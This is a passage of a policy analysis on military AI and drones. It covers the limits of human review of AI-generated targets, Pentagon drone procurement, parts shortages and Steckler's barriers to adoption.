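Below the nuclear level the rule is much harder to apply because someone has to decide which attacks are escalatory. A strike on a warehouse is routine unless the warehouse holds an ally's soldiers. A data centre may run delivery apps, an enemy's targeting software or both, and RUSI argues that militaries cannot reliably tell which. If software does the sorting, the human sees only the attacks it flags as escalatory. Attacks that are minor individually can also be escalatory together. A thousand strikes in one night would look to the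 country under attack like the start of a major war.

### Reviewing thousands of targets a day

Maven gives some idea of how much human checking is practical. It began in 2017 and relied mainly on computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, before its developers added large language models. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Steckler, 2026), cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The official estimated that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

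These figures describe capacity, although some retellings treat them as strikes. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, which traces the numbers to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes American forces as "hitting" that many targets. The war with Iran suggests that they strike fewer than 5,000 targets a day. Steckler counts more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. The pace was much higher at the start, when Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

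If officers spent ten minutes reviewing each of 5,000 targets, they would need about 833 hours, or 104 eight-hour shifts. The table compares this with lower rates and shows what would happen if a headquarters kept only the 21 reviewers it needed for 1,000 targets.

| Targets a day | Eight-hour shifts needed at ten minutes each | Time per target with 21 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 101 minutes |
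| 342 (average in Iran) | 7 | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 | 21 | 10 minutes |
| 5,000 | 104 | 2 minutes |

Ten minutes is an assumption, and actual waits for clearance have varied widely. Pilots told Steckler they waited five minutes for permission to attack in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Those waits include more than reading a file, but an hour of review for each of 5,000 targets would take 625 eight-hour shifts. Planners can also check fixed targets such as air bases long before a war, which leaves more time during the war to review targets that move.

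A hundred and four reviewers is not many for armed forces with more than a million people on active duty, so human review at Maven's speed is possible if a government chooses to pay for it and can find enough people with the legal and intelligence training. The numbers do not support the claim that AI has made human approval impractical. However, approval could easily become a formality if the software improved while the staff stayed the same size.

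Even a full staff might miss errors. If 1% of 5,000 daily targets were wrong, reviewers would have to find 50 mistakes among 4,950 correct recommendations, often using evidence that the same software had selected. People tend to stop checking a system carefully after it has repeatedly been right. Reviewing only severe or escalatory attacks would reduce the workload considerably. If 2% of the targets qualified, two reviewers could give each one ten minutes. But the other 4,900 would proceed with less scrutiny or none, and strikes that aren't considered escalatory can still kill civilians.

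Speed has not won the war either, and Steckler finds that bombing on this scale has brought little strategic success. Investigators are examining an airstrike on a school in Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers, though Steckler does not attribute it to AI. He sees a place for full autonomy in defensive tasks, such as intercepting a missile headed for a city. But he argues that weighing harm to civilians still requires a person's judgement, and that carelessly handing such decisions to AI could start a race to the bottom with adversaries, a danger that "Superintelligence Strategy" also describes in section 3.3.1.

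### Who sets the limits

Current American policy gives the people in charge much discretion over how closely humans control autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Steckler calls the wording deliberately loose. An officer who studies a target for ten minutes and one who clicks through a list could both claim to meet the requirement.

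Anthropic tried to set firmer limits as a supplier by seeking assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, arguing that the designation was retaliation for its speech. A government can reasonably worry about a supplier that could change a weapon's software during a war. But if the Pentagon can penalise suppliers in this way, companies will find it risky to insist on their own limits. The care that "Superintelligence Strategy" asks for will then depend largely on the armed forces, which gain speed by relaxing it.

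## How far have states got, and what stands in the way?

The United States has adopted policies much like those the paper recommends on drones and military AI, but by late 2026 it had received few of the drones. All the small attack drones it expects to order by February 2027 would equal about twelve days of Ukrainian production. The main obstacle used to be money, but now American firms cannot find enough parts made outside China, and the armed forces are slow to change how they fight.

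There is no sign that "Superintelligence Strategy" prompted these policies. The Biden administration started a programme to buy cheap drones in 2023, well before the paper appeared, and Army officials link their drone effort to the war in Ukraine.

### American policy since March 2025

On 6 June 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance". It directs federal departments to favour American-made drones and protect the drone supply chain from foreign control, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Commerce Seeks Comments on UAS Imports in New Section 232 Investigation*. Trump's AI Action Plan, released in July, said the country "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy calling for an "AI-first" force. Steckler points out that this strategy asks the military to reinvent how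 it operates, which is bolder than the careful integration that "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends for command and control.

AI software has spread faster than autonomous drones. Steckler finds that the software mostly helps people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Wider use will need more computing power. When his paper came out in August 2026, Congress had not approved the $4.2 billion the Pentagon wanted for "sovereign AI infrastructure".

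The Pentagon's main attempt to create a drone industry is the Drone Dominance Program, which has a budget of about $1.1 billion. It picks suppliers through contests called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the competing aircraft. The goal announced in December 2025 was about 340,000 small drones over two years, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. By September 2026 the stated goal was more than 200,000 by 2027, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The two figures may cover different periods.

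The first contest produced 11 winners in March 2026, who were to share orders for 30,000 drones worth up to $150 million (DroneXL, 2026). They had four and a half months to deliver. By 25 August, more than five months later, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones that the programme's tracker listed as ordered, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Only three firms had finished, and one firm's drones were still awaiting inspection.

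The drones improved quickly. In the second contest, held in August, all 11 models tested at long range flew 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of the drones in the first had managed 10. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the new winners. Inside Unmanned Systems links Perennial Autonomy, which won the long-range category, to the paper's co-author Eric Schmidt. The company also holds a $500 million Pentagon contract for attack and interceptor drones, so Schmidt appears to have a direct financial stake in the paper's advice.

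Travis Metz, who runs the programme, acknowledged in July 2026 that the United States was still in the earliest and hardest phase of building a drone industry. He told Mike Stone of Reuters that Ukraine would make six to seven million small first-person-view attack drones that year (about 500,000 a month). American orders would reach just under 200,000 by February 2027. The 13,440 drones delivered by late August amount to less than a day of Ukrainian production. The gap is due partly to a lack of American factories and partly to American law, which forbids Chinese parts that Ukraine can buy. Metz expects growth to become easier once the first domestic capacity exists.

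In October, according to Oliverio, Hegseth asked for a further one-time sum of roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 already included $53.6 billion under the Drone Dominance name, including $16.9 billion for unmanned systems and $14.4 billion for defences against them. Hegseth spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year", a steep rise from the summer's deliveries even if he meant the fiscal year that had just begun.

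In November, the Pentagon announced the delivery of more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. But more than 24,000 of them were counter-drone systems and only about 1,300 were attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

### The shortage of parts

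The Pentagon is trying to buy more drones while tightening the rules on what they may contain. On 23 July 2026 it made "a wholly domestic" supply chain for small drones its ultimate goal. Metz estimated that "the vast majority" of drones bought in an earlier phase had contained Chinese motors. The second contest banned Chinese-made brushless motors and battery packs. In August the government announced tariffs of 100% on certain large drones and critical components and 25% on smaller drones and some other parts, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Many of these take effect on 9 February 2027. The tariffs should help American parts makers win orders, but they will raise drone makers' costs if domestic parts are still scarce then.

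Inside Unmanned Systems gives the parts shortage as the likely reason for the late deliveries, and lists motors, batteries, sensors, chips and navigation systems among the scarce items. War on the Rocks counts 135 companies in the government's catalogue of approved parts suppliers, but that number is a poor guide to how soon the shortage will end, because a listed company may make very few motors.

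The Pentagon's largest response so far is a conditional commitment of up to $820 million to Performance Drone Works (PDW), an Alabama drone maker. The financing would help PDW make propulsion, power-control and vision components at its plant in Huntsville and with local partners, according to TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts*. PDW must meet financial, legal and technical conditions before it becomes final.

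The Army is also turning depots that once made tank parts and artillery shells into a network of drone factories called SkyFoundry. Judson (2025), in *Army’s big drone ambition runs into the hard part*, reported a goal of 10,000 drones a month, about 2% of Ukraine's rate. The general in charge said at the time that the depots could make wiring harnesses but lacked the machinery for brushless motors. The Army opened a motor plant at its Tobyhanna depot in Pennsylvania on 30 June 2026, and two of the first motors helped set an endurance record of more than eight and a half hours, according to DCMA, the Pentagon agency that oversees contracts. The record suggests the motors are good, but the Army now has to make them in very large numbers.

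Magnets will probably be the last drone component for which the United States depends on China. Washington has sought guarantees from Beijing that it can keep buying the rare earths its own drones need, even as it bans Chinese drones, according to Scripps News' *US seeks Chinese rare earth guarantees to fuel American drone dominance*.

### Eight barriers to adoption

More motors would not be enough to give the United States an AI-equipped force. Steckler sorts the causes of delay into eight overlapping barriers: technical, cultural, bureaucratic, political, industrial, testing, integration and oversight. He draws on his time as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. His case study is autonomous drones, which face some problems that software does not, such as mass production. This method is good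 for explaining how adoption fails, but it cannot establish which barrier causes the most delay because he does not measure them.

The technical barrier is largely that small, cheap drones cannot carry much computing power. The best object-detection models perform roughly 30% worse on such hardware than in the laboratory, and models that reason about what they see are still too slow for combat. Every unmanned system in Ukraine therefore needs at least one human pilot, and the country trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

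Steckler saw the cultural barrier himself. From 2014 the Army paired Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones, which took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could handle. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat. The Army still named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for persisting with the pairing. It kept the pairing until 2025, after spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Steckler thinks this happened because the Army rewards officers who report success and gives junior leaders few ways to say that something isn't working.

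Steckler's main example of bureaucracy as an obstacle is Replicator, the Biden administration's drone programme. It was meant to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but delivered hundreds, most of them Switchblades costing about $100,000 each. Two officials who worked on it told Steckler that procedure was a major cause of the shortfall. Replicator had no budget of its own, so the armed services supplied the money and required it to use existing contracts. One office handled the Switchblade's airframe and another its munition. Officials who worked on a disappointing programme have a reason to blame its rules, and Steckler also attributes the low output to weak manufacturing.

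Congress can keep old equipment in service against the military's wishes. The Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on a drone that copes better with jamming. Appropriations committees have repeatedly refused to allow it.

Labour costs add to the industrial problem. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns. Another manufacturer said building drones in the United States without Chinese components would cost "literally 100 times" as much. That may be true of a few parts, but the first Gauntlet was to pay its winners at most $5,000 a drone, about ten times the price of a typical Ukrainian one.

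A small company can sometimes get round these problems. SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, copied Iran's Shahed to make a long-range attack drone called LUCAS. The company won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later. Steckler cautions that nobody outside the company knows how many of the drones it can make.

Integration means fitting a new system into a unit's training and tactics, and it depends heavily on trust. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, a warship captain delayed an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. The Pentagon has since begun reorganising. Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, reports that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 and that it should begin work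 late in 2027. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, reports that the Army is setting up a separate command for autonomous systems. These headquarters could write the doctrine that Replicator never had. They will do less to resolve a captain's doubts unless the expertise also reaches ships and battalions, which is why Steckler wants the military to train AI specialists as fighting personnel.

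Oversight is a barrier because people still have to make some decisions even when the technology works. For example, American crews under attack can return fire without the usual clearance, but no rules of engagement settle whether an autonomous drone can act in self-defence.

### What a major war would change

Steckler expects a total war with a country such as China to lower most of these barriers, though by different amounts.

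| Barrier | Likely effect of a war with a peer |
|---|---|
| Political | Among the first to fall, as Congress passes budgets quickly |
| Bureaucratic | Falls at about the same time, as officials accept more risk |
| Cultural | Persists at first, then gives way under the pressure of combat |
| Technical | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Testing | Speeds up, though commanders still insist on basic reliability |
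| Industrial | Output rises, but missing components and high labour costs remain |
| Integration | Stays complex and may take months or years |
| Oversight | Some approvals speed up, but people still authorise force |

Ukraine's experience broadly supports this forecast. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it has cut that to as little as two weeks. But after years of trying to replace Chinese components, it still needs them.

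The improvement might also come too late. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, but the first arrived only in August 2024, and pilots needed several more months to use them consistently. This took so long even though the aircraft were proven and Ukraine was already at war. The American build-up in the Second World War is a more encouraging precedent, but the country had two years to prepare before it joined the fighting. Even then, it rushed the B-29 bomber into production and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire. If Steckler is right, a government has to secure parts and train units in peacetime, when the political pressure to do so is weakest.

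### Why keep testing and oversight?

Steckler would modernise testing and human oversight but keep both, because soldiers will not use weapons they do not trust. The Pentagon bought the Switchblade quickly through Replicator, but the drone performed poorly in Ukraine because limited early testing had left it unprepared for jamming. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. Those cuts may get some weapons into service sooner, but they also make soldiers more likely to discover faults in battle.

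How much testing a weapon needs depends on its price and what it can do. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a cheap drone fails, "we simply stop using it." That is sensible for a $500 drone with a human pilot, but it would be reckless for an expensive system that chooses its own targets. For complex systems, Steckler wants specialists to attack the AI as an enemy would, by corrupting its training data and fooling its sensors. He also recommends more simulated and live test ranges, minimum standards for working with other equipment, and anonymous channels through which troops can report failures.

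He also supports oversight because careless delegation could make governments readier to use force. He would exempt some defensive tasks, but admits that the line between defence and attack is blurred. A Ukrainian unit that strikes to repel an advance is arguably doing both. He therefore most emphasises a clear and enforceable system of accountability, in which a particular person answers for each use of force, even though this would slow some attacks.

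### States that cannot build whole supply chains

Ukraine began mass-producing drones without first making its own parts. According to the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, the country relied on emergency imports in 2022, introduced government incentives and built local prototypes in 2023, and assembled drones domestically in 2024 and 2025 while still depending on imports. This is probably the quickest route for a state with little industry, but it requires China to keep selling parts, so it would suit Poland much better than Taiwan.

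Allied sourcing is slower to arrange but safer in a conflict with China. Skycutter, a British company working with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, won the first Gauntlet. Skycutter told Axios (*U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game*, 2026) that SkyFall makes 123,000 drones a month and that the two firms had redesigned their entry to exclude Chinese parts. Britain supplied a partner and market access without needing a mass-production industry of its own.

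The United States is using its buying power to turn this kind of partnership into domestic production. Metz said the Ukrainian companies in the second contest must make drones in America to win future orders. All six invited firms had formed joint ventures with American manufacturers or were moving towards them. One of them, General Cherry, agreed to work with Wilcox Industries of New Hampshire. A small country could not easily demand the same terms, because its orders would be too small to justify a new factory.

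Buyers also need to know what is inside the equipment. TechRadar reported that Britain's navy found its K3 Scout surveillance drones were sending "heartbeat communications" to China, and disconnected the drones from the internet. Inspecting components takes skilled staff, but it costs much less than making them.

In *Deterrence in the New AI Age*, an article for the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, Dev argues that smaller powers cannot afford to duplicate entire semiconductor supply chains. The article does not mention "Superintelligence Strategy" or MAIM, but its argument counts against the paper's recommendation to manufacture advanced AI chips at home, since few states could follow it.

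The objection only partly applies to drones. Dev thinks India could plausibly put AI on frontline drones, because small specialised models run on older types of chip, and India does not depend entirely on TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, for those. Assembling drones is cheaper still. But Steckler warns that China is on track to control the market for older chips, and a small state would also struggle to make its own magnets and battery materials. Dev advises India to combine its own processors with parts from several foreign partners in its defence electronics, and the same approach could work for drones.

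A drone built entirely from trusted parts may still rely on a foreign company for its communications. Dev recounts that in September 2022, Elon Musk reportedly ordered a cut in Starlink satellite internet service during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and drones watching Russian forces lost their connection. Partly for this reason, Dev recommends AI that runs on the drone.
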